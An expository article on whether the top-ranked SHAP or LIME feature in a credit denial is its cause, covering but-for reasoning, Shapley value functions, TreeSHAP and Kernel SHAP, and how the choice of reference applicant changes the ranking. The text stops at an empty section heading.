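# Feature attribution in credit decisions: whether the top-ranked feature is the cause

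## Credit scores, denials and what it means to cause one

Feature attribution methods explain a statistical model's output in a single case. The model takes in features, such as the share of available credit a person is using or the number of late payments on file, and the attribution method gives each feature a number for its share in the output. In consumer lending, the output is an estimate of how likely an applicant is to default, and the case that needs explaining is usually a denial. US law requires lenders to state their principal reasons for denying credit, and lenders increasingly find these reasons with an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME. In one procedure in FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed with a group of large banks, the lender sorts the reasons by size and reports the top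 five.

The top-ranked reason for a denial is not necessarily its cause, although an applicant will naturally take it for one. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example from a set of German loan applications from the 1970s. A model put one applicant's risk at 70 percent, against a limit of 25 percent. The feature with the largest attribution was the length of the loan, which was 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants. A language model turned the ranking into a letter that described the length as "the most influential factor working against your application". The size of the attribution does not by itself show whether the lender would have approved a shorter loan, or whether the borrower would have been more likely to repay one.

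### From a credit record to a denial

Credit scores are calculated from credit records, which credit-reporting agencies compile from lenders, courts and debt collectors. A record lists a person's accounts with their balances, limits and payment histories, along with bankruptcies, debts in collection and recent applications for credit. Model builders turn these entries into features such as utilization, which is the outstanding balance divided by the credit limit. In the traditional method, described in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), they divide each feature into ranges. For utilization, these might be above 90 percent, 50 to 90 percent and below 50 percent. Each range earns a fixed number of points, and the score is the sum of the points over about eight to fifteen features.

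Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression, a model that adds up contributions on the scale of log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the model sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where each x is a feature and each β a weight estimated from past loans. A default probability of 50 percent gives log-odds of 0, and 20 percent gives about −1.4. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, point out that such a model comes with its own attribution, because the product of weight and feature is exactly what that feature added. Many newer credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees instead. In those the effect of utilization can depend on the payment history, and there is no single weight to read off, which is why lenders turn to a separate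 attribution method.

Scores that consumers see, such as FICO, mostly run from 300 to 850, and higher is better. Some lenders' own models instead assign a higher score to a higher estimated risk of default. From here on, "score" is used in this second sense.

The lender turns a score into a decision by picking a cutoff and denying applicants who score above it. Each lender sets its own cutoff according to how much risk it wants to carry. A lender may also use two cutoffs, as in FinRegLab's example, on the consumer scale, of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and looks more closely at the rest. The predicted label is the class that the model and cutoff together assign to an applicant, here "deny".

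The model learned from a different label, called the outcome label. To create it, the lender took past borrowers' records from one date and checked, typically 18 to 24 months later, what had happened to their loans. The label's meaning depends on a definition that somebody chose. According to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, scores built on credit-bureau data predict whether a person will fall 90 days or more behind on any obligation within 24 months. Geng and colleagues used 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, where a written-off loan counted as 1 and a fully repaid loan as 0.

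The two labels often differ. The Federal Reserve reports that about 40 percent of people with FICO scores below 520 who got new accounts went on to a serious delinquency or something comparable. That is a very bad rate for a lender, but most of these people did not. A denied applicant usually has no outcome label at all, since the lender observes repayment only on accounts it opened. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a population in which every outcome was known. The default rate was 3.3 percent among the 69 percent of applicants approved under one policy, and 8.7 percent in the whole population. A real lender would have seen only the lower figure. So when a denied applicant asks what caused the label, the label is "deny", because there is no default to explain.

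The applicant is also asking for a local explanation, an account of the model's output for one person. General statements about credit scores don't provide that. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Understand your credit score* advises that paying on time has the greatest impact on a score, and the Federal Reserve, citing FICO's developer, attributes about 35 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy to payment history. Both statements can be true and still be of no use to someone who was denied despite never having paid late.

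### Four questions about one denial

"What caused this label?" can mean several things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a bank could tell a rejected applicant either which feature mattered most or which change would have reversed the decision. At least two more questions are worth asking: what the applicant could do to get approved, and what makes people default. A hypothetical applicant shows how much the answers can differ.

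Last year Ines's employer cut her hours. She put groceries on her credit cards, which are now at 90 percent of their limits, and she missed one payment. Her oldest account is a year old. She applies for an $11,000 loan. The lender compares her with a reference, in this case an approved applicant with 30 percent utilization, no missed payments, a ten-year-old account and a request for $10,000.

The reference has a score of −3.0 in log-odds, or a default probability of about 5 percent. Utilization of 90 percent instead of 30 adds 1.2, and every extra thousand dollars adds 0.2. The model also adds 1.6 if a file is less than three years old and has a missed payment, but neither adds anything on its own. Ines's score is therefore −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 0, a default probability of 50 percent. The lender denies her because her score is above the cutoff of −1.4.

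| Feature | Ines | Reference | Contribution | Ines's score after replacing this feature alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 90% | 30% | 1.2 | −1.2 | deny |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.6 | approve |
| Age of oldest account | 1 year | 10 years | 0.8 | −1.6 | approve |
| Amount requested | $11,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 | −0.2 | deny |

Utilization contributed most to the score, accounting for 1.2 of the 3.0 points that separate Ines from the reference. The 1.6 points for a missed payment on a young file belong to two features jointly, and a method like SHAP splits them evenly, 0.8 each. The notice would therefore list "credit utilization too high" first.

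Utilization did not decide the case, though. If Ines had the reference's utilization and nothing else changed, her score would be −1.2, still above the cutoff. Removing the missed payment instead would lower her score by the full 1.6, and she would be approved. Giving her the older account instead would also get her approved. Missed payments and account age are therefore both but-for features, meaning that a change in either one alone would have led the lender to approve her. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a credit notice with the same defect, in which the factors with the largest shares are not the ones whose correction would lower the score most.

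Ines can't change either but-for feature in time to get the loan this month. She can't undo a missed payment, and an account ages only with time. She also has no savings to pay down the cards. But she can ask for a smaller loan. At $3,000 her score falls by 1.6 and the lender approves her, so the feature she can act on is the one with the smallest contribution in the table. (The loan amount was not a but-for feature when the replacement value was $10,000, but it is at $3,000, so a but-for claim is incomplete unless it states the replacement value.) Many applicants have no such option. FinRegLab mentions past bankruptcies, which stay on credit reports for years and which a lender must still disclose if they were a principal reason for the denial.

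In this example, people default because they lose income, which is not among the model's features. Ines's hours were cut, so she ran up her cards and missed a payment, and she may miss the next one. The Federal Reserve notes that high utilization may reflect a financial setback such as a loss of income, and FinRegLab lists job loss among the changes that can quickly make a model's predictions worse. If a relative paid Ines's cards down to 30 percent, her score would drop by 1.2 as soon as her credit record was updated, but her wages would not change. The smaller debt might well make her more likely to repay a new loan, but how much more depends on her finances, and the 1.2 does not measure it.

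### Setting a feature and observing it

Much of the confusion between these questions comes from treating observing a feature as if it were the same as setting it. Observing a feature reveals association, meaning what tends to occur with it. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, suppose applicants who are alike in everything except their card accounts default 10 percent of the time, and learning one applicant's card balances and limits raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A lender should use that information to predict default, but, as Sudjianto and Burakov say, the increase is not the effect of an intervention on the balance. People with balances near their limits may default more often because of whatever led them to borrow that much.

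An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value and leaves the other features as they were. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to x.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the difference between observing an input's value and setting it. A model has two yes-or-no inputs, and its output copies the first. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each is 1 half the time. Observing that the second input is 1 therefore raises the expected output from one half to 1, but setting that input to 1 doesn't change the output, because the model never uses it. In a credit model, the inputs might be two flags for heavy card use that always appear together, only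 one of which is in the formula.

Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, but this claim covers only the technical system, not how the features are related in the outside world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the distinction precise by defining two kinds of irrelevance. A feature is irrelevant to the model if the output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. It is causally irrelevant to the real outcome if setting its value leaves the distribution of that outcome unchanged. A feature can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in the other. The model might rely heavily on a symptom of financial trouble that has no effect on repayment, or leave out the trouble itself, which does affect repayment.

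Causal claims about a model's score are unusually easy to check because the lender has the whole mechanism. The lender can change one input, hold the rest fixed and rerun the model to get the new score, with no sampling error or hidden common cause. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation shows what would have been different, as a rerun does. FinRegLab describes a test some lenders already use, in which they copy values from a strong applicant into a denied applicant's record, score the altered record and check that the estimated risk has gone down.

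A rerun gives an exact result only for the swap the lender made, and some swaps create impossible records. If the lender sets utilization to 30 percent but leaves a balance of $9,000 on a limit of $10,000, no applicant could have that record, but the model will still score it. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing balance, limit and utilization together.

Nobody can rerun Ines's year with her hours restored. A lender can compare her with borrowers who had lower card balances, but they probably also differed from her in income, savings and luck, and the lender can see repayment only for the borrowers it approved. Finding out what makes people miss payments requires either an experiment or assumptions about how the people being compared differ. Those assumptions can be disputed, whereas the output of a rerun cannot.

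### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behavior for a given input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this definition alone cannot settle whether "utilization" was the right thing to tell Ines, because a bare ranking can be read in more than one way. If "utilization" at the top means that utilization had the largest share in the gap between her score and the reference's, the explanation is faithful, at least for anyone who accepts an even split of the joint 1.6. If it means that the lender would have approved her with lower card balances, the explanation is false, as one rerun of the model shows.

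In either case, an explanation is accurate if it matches the model. Suppose the German lender's model penalized long loans because of an accident in the old data, though long loans were no riskier than short ones. An explanation that ranked loan length first could still be perfectly faithful, since the length would have raised the score.

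## How SHAP and LIME rank the features behind a score

Attribution is easiest when a model only adds up the contributions of its features. Suppose a lender's logistic regression adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for each late payment, 2.0 for 100 percent utilization of a card's limit (and proportionally less for lower utilization) and 0.3 for each inquiry. An inquiry is a note on the credit record that a lender checked it because the person had applied for credit. The lender denies an applicant with two late payments, 90 percent utilization and three inquiries. The reference is an approved applicant with no late payments, 30 percent utilization and one inquiry.

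| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Reference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Utilization | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Inquiries | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |

The applicant's score is 2.8 higher than the reference's, and the three contributions add up to that difference. Utilization ranks first. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule as b(xᴰ − xᴬ), the weight times the difference between the denied applicant's value and the approved applicant's. The intercept drops out because both scores include it. For a scorecard that assigns points to ranges of values, the contribution is the difference in points.

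Once the lender has picked the reference, the ranking leaves little to dispute. If the lender reruns the model with the reference's utilization, the score falls by 1.2 whatever values the other two features have, and no other single replacement lowers it as much. So in an additive model, the feature with the largest share of the gap is also the one whose replacement lowers the score most, though a drop of 1.2 may not bring the applicant under the cutoff.

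### Averaging over orders

Suppose the lender's next model also adds 0.6 when an applicant has both a late payment and at least three inquiries. The applicant meets both conditions and the reference meets neither, so the gap between their scores grows to 3.4. We can change the reference into the applicant one feature at a time. If late payments change first, they raise the score by 1.0, and the model adds the extra 0.6 when the inquiries change. If inquiries change first, the model adds the 0.6 when the late payments change, so late payments raise the score by 1.6.

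The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same problem in 1953, when he asked how players who earn something together should divide it. His solution was to average over every order in which the players could arrive. Three features can enter in six orders:

| Order of entry | Late payments | Utilization | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments, utilization, inquiries | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
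| late payments, inquiries, utilization | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| utilization, late payments, inquiries | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| utilization, inquiries, late payments | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| inquiries, late payments, utilization | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| inquiries, utilization, late payments | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **1.3** | **1.2** | **0.9** |

In general, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

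where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The value function v(S) gives the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent, which for now means that they have the reference's values. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already in place. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods. Late payments enter first in a third of the orders, right after utilization alone in a sixth, right after inquiries alone in a sixth and last in a third. Their value is therefore 1.0/3 + 1.0/6 + 1.6/6 + 1.6/3 = 1.3.

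Late payments now rank first, by 0.1. Ines's joint 1.6 is split evenly for the same reason. Her missed payment enters after her account age in half of all orders and before it in the rest.

None of this describes a process inside the model. The model runs once, with all of the applicant's values in place, and no feature arrives before another. The case for averaging rests on four properties of the result:

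- The contributions add up to the gap between the two scores (efficiency).
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero (the dummy property).
- If a score is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two (linearity).
- Two features that make the same difference to every set get the same amount (symmetry).

Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which the example illustrates. Any value function is a sum of pieces, each of which contributes only when every member of some group is present. Here the pieces are 1.0 for late payments, 1.2 for utilization, 0.6 for inquiries, and another 0.6 for late payments and inquiries together. By the dummy property, features outside a group get nothing from its piece. By symmetry and efficiency, the group's members share the piece equally. By linearity,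 each feature's total is the sum of its shares, so late payments get 1.0 + 0.3, utilization gets 1.2, and inquiries get 0.6 + 0.3.

The proof also shows that the ranking depends partly on convention. Late payments outrank utilization only because they get half of the joint 0.6. With less than a third of it, they would rank second. An equal split is a sensible default, but nothing in the model could confirm or refute it. The Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, gives equal weight to every set instead of every order and does not satisfy efficiency. If a model adds an amount to the score only when three features occur together, the Shapley value assigns each feature a third of that amount. The Banzhaf value assigns each a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned.

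Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, though researchers had already applied Shapley values to individual predictions. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a somewhat different list of properties, which includes consistency. If a lender switches to a model in which late payments make at least as much difference as before, whatever the other features are, consistency requires that the attribution to late payments not go down. These properties are reasonable demands on a rule for dividing up a score, but none of them involves the cutoff, the applicant's options or repayment, so satisfying them can't show that the top feature decided the case or is worth changing.

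### What stands in for an absent feature

A credit model needs a value for every input, so a lender can't leave utilization out. The value function defines what replaces it, and three versions are common. In the table, x is the applicant's values, r is a reference's values, and f is the model. The last column gives the value function's result for the additive scorecard, excluding the intercept, when only utilization is present.

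| Version | What replaces the absent features | v(S) | Utilization alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the values of one reference | f(x on S, r elsewhere) | 2.1 |
| Interventional, or marginal | the values of each member of a reference group in turn; the scores are then averaged | average over r of f(x on S, r elsewhere) | 2.3 |
| Conditional | the values found among people who share the applicant's values on S | average of f among people who match x on S | 3.0 |

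The first figure, 2.1, is 2.0 × 0.9 for the applicant's utilization plus 0.3 for the reference's single inquiry. For the second, suppose the reference group averages 0.4 late payments and one inquiry. These add 0.2 and 0.3 to the 1.8 from utilization, which gives 2.3. For the third, suppose people with 90 percent utilization average 1.2 late payments and two inquiries. These add 0.6 each, which gives 3.0. People with nearly full cards tend to have other problems on their records, and the conditional version counts those problems toward utilization before it adds the applicant's own late payments and inquiries.

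An interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline values over all members of the reference group. Lundberg and Lee show that, for an additive scorecard, it equals the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's mean. The conditional version gives the same result as the interventional one when the features are independent, but credit features are not. It can also give a share to a feature that the model never uses. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), by analysts at the card issuer Discover, calls interventional attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data". A denied applicant is asking about the lender's model, so the baseline and interventional versions suit that question better.

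Shapley's theorem doesn't help with this choice, because it identifies a unique rule only after the value function has been chosen. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the uniqueness claim meaningless in practice because the literature contains so many versions with such different results. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but some of their methods for estimating it assume independent features, which turns it into the interventional version. A lender that reports only that it used SHAP therefore hasn't specified what it compared the applicant with.

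### TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula requires a value for every set of features. For each applicant, that means about a million sets with 20 features and about a billion with 30. Nair and colleagues consider 20 features still manageable. With more features, a lender needs a shortcut or an estimate.

TreeSHAP is a faster way to compute SHAP values for models built from decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* introduced it in 2018. Because a boosted model is a sum of trees, linearity lets the algorithm treat each tree separately and add up the results. Within one tree, many different sets of features lead to the same leaf, so the algorithm goes down the tree and tracks what proportion of all sets reaches each leaf instead of listing every set. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the worst-case number of steps is proportional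 to D² for trees of depth D, compared with M·2ᴹ for M features by the direct method. With 30 features and trees five splits deep, D² is more than a billion times smaller than M·2ᴹ.

TreeSHAP's result is exact, but its two variants compute different things. For example, suppose a tree with a single split gives 1.0 to anyone with more than 80 percent utilization and −0.5 to everyone else, and 30 percent of past borrowers were above the split. When utilization is absent, the path-dependent variant averages the two branches, weighted by the number of past borrowers in each, which gives 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05. An applicant at 90 percent utilization scores 1.0, so utilization's share is 1.0 − (−0.05) = 1.05. The interventional variant replaces the absent feature with actual reference values. With a single reference at 30 percent utilization, the absent value is −0.5 and the same applicant's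 share is 1.5.

Current versions of the SHAP software library run the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant if not. This data is an optional argument, and omitting it changes what the numbers mean.

Filom and colleagues show that with correlated features, path-dependent TreeSHAP matches neither the interventional nor the conditional Shapley value, even on very large datasets. They also construct two trees that produce the same output for every input but arrange their splits differently. For a sizable part of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree, while the interventional Shapley values are identical. The way the training software arranges the splits doesn't affect an applicant's score, so it shouldn't affect the reason given for a denial.

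Kernel SHAP works for any model, including neural networks, because all it requires is the ability to run the model. It draws a sample of feature sets and scores a mixture of applicant and background values for each. It then fits a linear formula with one on-off variable per feature, by a regression in which a set of s features out of n has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has about 0.0014. The sets with no features and with all features have infinite weight, which forces the formula to reproduce both the background score and the applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the regression includes every set, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

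SHAP values calculated from a sample of feature sets are estimates, so two runs can give different results. By default, the SHAP library evaluates 2n + 2,048 sets for a model with n features. With 30 features, that is 2,108 of about a billion possible sets. Since version 0.47, the library has also kept only ten features unless the user asks for more, so a feature that the model uses may show a zero because it missed the top ten.

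When a lender names the top SHAP feature, it is claiming that this feature has the largest share, averaged over feature orderings, of the difference between the applicant's score and either the score of a single reference or the average score of a reference group. This is true whichever algorithm computes the SHAP values.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is based on the idea that even a complicated model may be nearly linear among applicants similar to a given one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out the algorithm, which would work as follows for a credit applicant.

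LIME first makes perhaps several thousand altered copies of the applicant's record. One copy might have 84 percent utilization and two late payments, and another might have 93 percent utilization and one late payment. LIME then runs each copy through the lender's model and records the output.

Next, LIME weights the copies by their closeness to the applicant. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a width that the user picks. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02, so distant copies hardly count.

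LIME then fits a small linear model g to the weighted copies by minimizing

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where z is a copy, π(z) its weight and f(z) the lender's output for it. To keep the explanation short, g may use at most K features. A first regression picks the K features and a second estimates their coefficients. Finally, the user reads off the coefficients and takes the largest as the top feature.

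Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the lender's model is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, no linear formula will represent it faithfully. But the user can measure how well g matches the model on the altered copies, and a careful lender would do this before relying on the coefficients.

A LIME coefficient and a Shapley share can differ even when both are correct. On the additive scorecard, LIME fitted to log-odds would recover the weights of 2.0 for utilization, 0.5 for late payments and 0.3 for inquiries. Utilization comes first here as well, but this ranking depends on the unit of measurement. If the lender recorded utilization in percentage points, its coefficient would be 0.02 and it would come last, while its Shapley share would still be 0.02 × 60 = 1.2.

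Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would remove the dependence on units, but a second difference would remain. Suppose another applicant has 30 percent utilization, the same as the reference, and six late payments. The model is unchanged, so utilization still has the largest coefficient, 2.0, but it contributes nothing to this applicant's gap from the reference. Late payments contribute 3.0.

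The reverse can happen too. Suppose a different model's score rises with utilization by 2.4 per unit up to 80 percent and then levels off. For the applicant at 90 percent, utilization still accounts for 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 of the gap. But if most of the weight is on copies within a few points of 90 percent, the fitted coefficient will be close to zero. That is accurate, since going from 90 to 85 percent would not lower the score. The coefficient measures how fast the score changes around the applicant's current position, and the Shapley share measures how much of the distance from the reference the feature covers. A lender that gives the top LIME feature as the main reason for a denial is therefore reporting a local rate of change, when the applicant probably wanted to know what was wrong with the application.

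All this applies to LIME when it varies features by amounts. In the original text and image examples, LIME instead switches features on and off, for instance by deleting words. A lender could likewise switch each feature between the applicant's value and the reference's, and on the additive scorecard the coefficients would then be 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6. In this form, LIME and Kernel SHAP are nearly the same regression and differ mainly in their weights. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to the gap or satisfy consistency.

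### A procedure for denials

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, designed their procedure specifically to explain denials. They rejected LIME because it fits a linear formula around the denied applicant, and that formula may not hold for an approved applicant with a very different profile. Instead, they use baseline Shapley on the log-odds scale, with an approved profile as the reference. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

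The lender first groups related features into factors, because credit records contain several measures of nearly the same thing, such as the number of accounts 30 days late, the number 60 days late and the amount past due. To avoid scoring unrealistic records, the lender switches all the features in a factor together from the reference's values to the applicant's, treating them as a single player in Shapley's game. The lender then computes each factor's Shapley value and reports the largest.

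Nair and colleagues tried this on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, with distributions taken from credit-bureau data. They trained a neural network on ten features and constrained it so that, for example, more late accounts could never lower the estimated risk. The cutoff was a default probability of 25 percent. Their reference profile used the 75th percentile of every feature and had a default probability of 1.6 percent.

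One denied applicant with several late accounts and a rather short credit history had a default probability of 85.8 percent. The applicant's score was 5.91 higher than the reference's in log-odds.

| Factor | Sum of the features' separate shares | Share when treated as one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (3 features) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit age (1 feature) | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances (2 features) | −0.173 | −0.328 |
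| Utilization (2 features) | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries (2 features) | 0 | 0 |

Late payments rank first whether their three features are grouped or ranked separately, but the grouping matters more than the table shows. The separate features had shares of 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984, so the largest was only a little ahead of credit age. If the model had received the same late payments as six features with shares of about 0.75 each, credit age would have ranked first. A lender that ranks features separately therefore tends to understate the importance of anything its model measures with many features.

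Grouping also changed the share of credit age, which is in a factor of its own, because the shares of a joint effect depend on the number of players. If an effect requires credit age and all three late-payment measures, credit age gets a quarter of it when the measures are separate players and half when they are grouped as one.

Sudjianto, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, and Burakov keep the general design in their later work, but they replace the constructed profile with real applicants who scored at or just below the cutoff. This can change which factor ranks first.

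The other denied applicant in the 2022 paper shows why the reference matters. This person had a 29.4 percent probability of default, no late payments, a short credit history and several recent inquiries. The procedure compared them with someone whose risk was 1.6 percent, a gap of 3.24 points. Credit age accounted for 1.925 of those points and inquiries for 1.173, so credit age would be the first reason on the notice. That would be correct in the sense that credit age explains more of the gap than any other factor. But the applicant was only 0.22 points from the cutoff, so most of the gap was the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

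## How the choice of comparison applicant changes the top feature

When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to the philosopher Peter Lipton and to Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things to each other. On this view, every explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not occur. For a denied applicant, P is the denial, and the question changes depending on whether Q is a bare approval, an excellent score or the score of an average applicant.

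A Shapley attribution is contrastive in the same way, because its contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude that the reference is part of the question and that someone should choose it deliberately rather than leave it to the software. In their example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, the useful comparison is with work that got an A−, not with the whole class's work.

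### One applicant, three references

The additive scorecard from the previous section had weights of 0.5 for late payments, 2.0 for utilization and 0.3 for inquiries. The denied applicant had two late payments, 90 percent utilization and three inquiries. In the table below, only the comparison applicant changes.

| Reference | Late payments | Utilization | Inquiries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, 30% utilization, 1 inquiry | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 2.8 |
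| 1 late payment, 80% utilization, 1 inquiry | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.6** | 1.3 |
| No late payments, 80% utilization, 1 inquiry | **1.0** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Utilization ranks first against the first reference, as before. Against the second, it contributes 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, and inquiries rank first with 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6. Late payments rank first against the third. Without the intercept, the applicant scores 3.7 and the references score 0.9, 2.4 and 1.9, so a lender with a cutoff of 2.5 would approve all three references. Each row is therefore a correct explanation of why the applicant scored worse than someone who would be approved.

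Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison applicant's value. If the comparison applicant has one late payment and one inquiry, utilization is the top feature when that person uses less than 60 percent of their available credit, and inquiries are the top feature when they use more. The top feature can change this way even in a simple model without interactions.

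In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) show the same effect in a boosted-tree model trained on a public credit dataset. They calculated SHAP values for one borrower, whose predicted risk was close to the median, against all borrowers, those who had repaid, and those who had defaulted. Monthly income ranked first against the first two groups. Against the defaulters, utilization and the number of times the borrower had been 90 days late ranked above income. Utilization raised the prediction relative to the first two groups but lowered it relative to the defaulters, probably because this borrower's utilization was higher than that of most people who repay and lower than that of most people who default.

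The top feature can also stay the same when the comparison applicants change. Merrick and Taly explained why a model rejected a high-income applicant at LendingClub, under a threshold that accepted 15 percent of applications. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first whether they compared the applicant with all applications (0.10 on the probability scale) or only with accepted ones (0.11). But the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 each in the first comparison to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in the second. The first comparison was mostly with other rejected applicants, who would tend to share the applicant's weaknesses. A notice that lists several reasons could therefore change even if the first reason stays the same.

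When the reference is a group, a feature's average contribution can also be close to zero even if the feature matters in nearly every comparison. Suppose an applicant on the scorecard has 50 percent utilization, while half the group has 10 percent and the other half has 90 percent. Utilization contributes 0.8 against the first half and −0.8 against the second, so its average contribution is zero. Merrick and Taly found a similar case in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a tiny average contribution, but it had the largest absolute contribution in over 60 percent of comparisons with a single reference. They recommend looking at the spread of contributions before relying on the average.

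### The references in use

Five kinds of reference cover most of what lenders and researchers do or propose.

| Reference | Question that the ranking answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | Why is this score higher than the average score? | The population includes denied applicants |
| All approved applicants | How does this record differ from those that passed? | Many of them have little in common with the applicant |
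| Applicants just past the cutoff | How does this record differ from a barely acceptable one? | People reach the same score with very different records |
| Favorable percentile profile | How does this record fall short of a good one? | Much of the gap lies beyond the cutoff |
| Nearest point on the decision boundary | What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | The point differs for each applicant and depends on how distance is measured |

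General-purpose SHAP work usually uses the population average as the comparison, and the software averages over a sample of the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that a different sample changes the distribution that SHAP approximates. Kumar and colleagues add that the data may contain no case whose output equals the average. For example, if a lender's applicants were all either very safe or very risky, none of them would have a score near the average.

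Comparing a person with a broad population also gives more weight to whatever makes that person unusual. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of an older man whose attributions heavily emphasized age and sex because the comparison group included many women and younger people. Comparing him with other older men would instead show how he differs from them. In lending, a short credit history would tend to stand out for almost any 20-year-old compared with the whole population, even one the lender approves.

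"Approved applicants" also needs a definition. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) distinguish a reference group with a different predicted label (people the model would approve) from one with a different outcome label (people who repaid). Only the first group fits a question about a denial, because the model would deny some of the people who repaid.

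Nair and colleagues report that constructed profiles are commonly made by setting the features at or near their maximum values, and they think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. They describe the nearest point on the decision boundary as the most favorable reference for the applicant, since it shows the smallest sufficient change. But they point out that the boundary is itself estimated from data, and that a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each has a different reference.

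In an additive model with straight-line effects, the nearest point has a worse defect. Measure each feature in standard deviations, and let bₖ be the weight of feature k. The shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, by t·bₖ, where t is the same for all features. Feature k then contributes

bₖ × t·bₖ = t·bₖ²

The features therefore rank in order of their squared weights, and the applicant's record affects only t. Every denied applicant would get the same top reason, except where a value is already at the end of its range. For example, someone with no inquiries cannot have fewer. Like a LIME coefficient, this ranking shows how sensitive the model is to each feature, but little about what is wrong with one person's file.

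### An experiment with near-passing applicants

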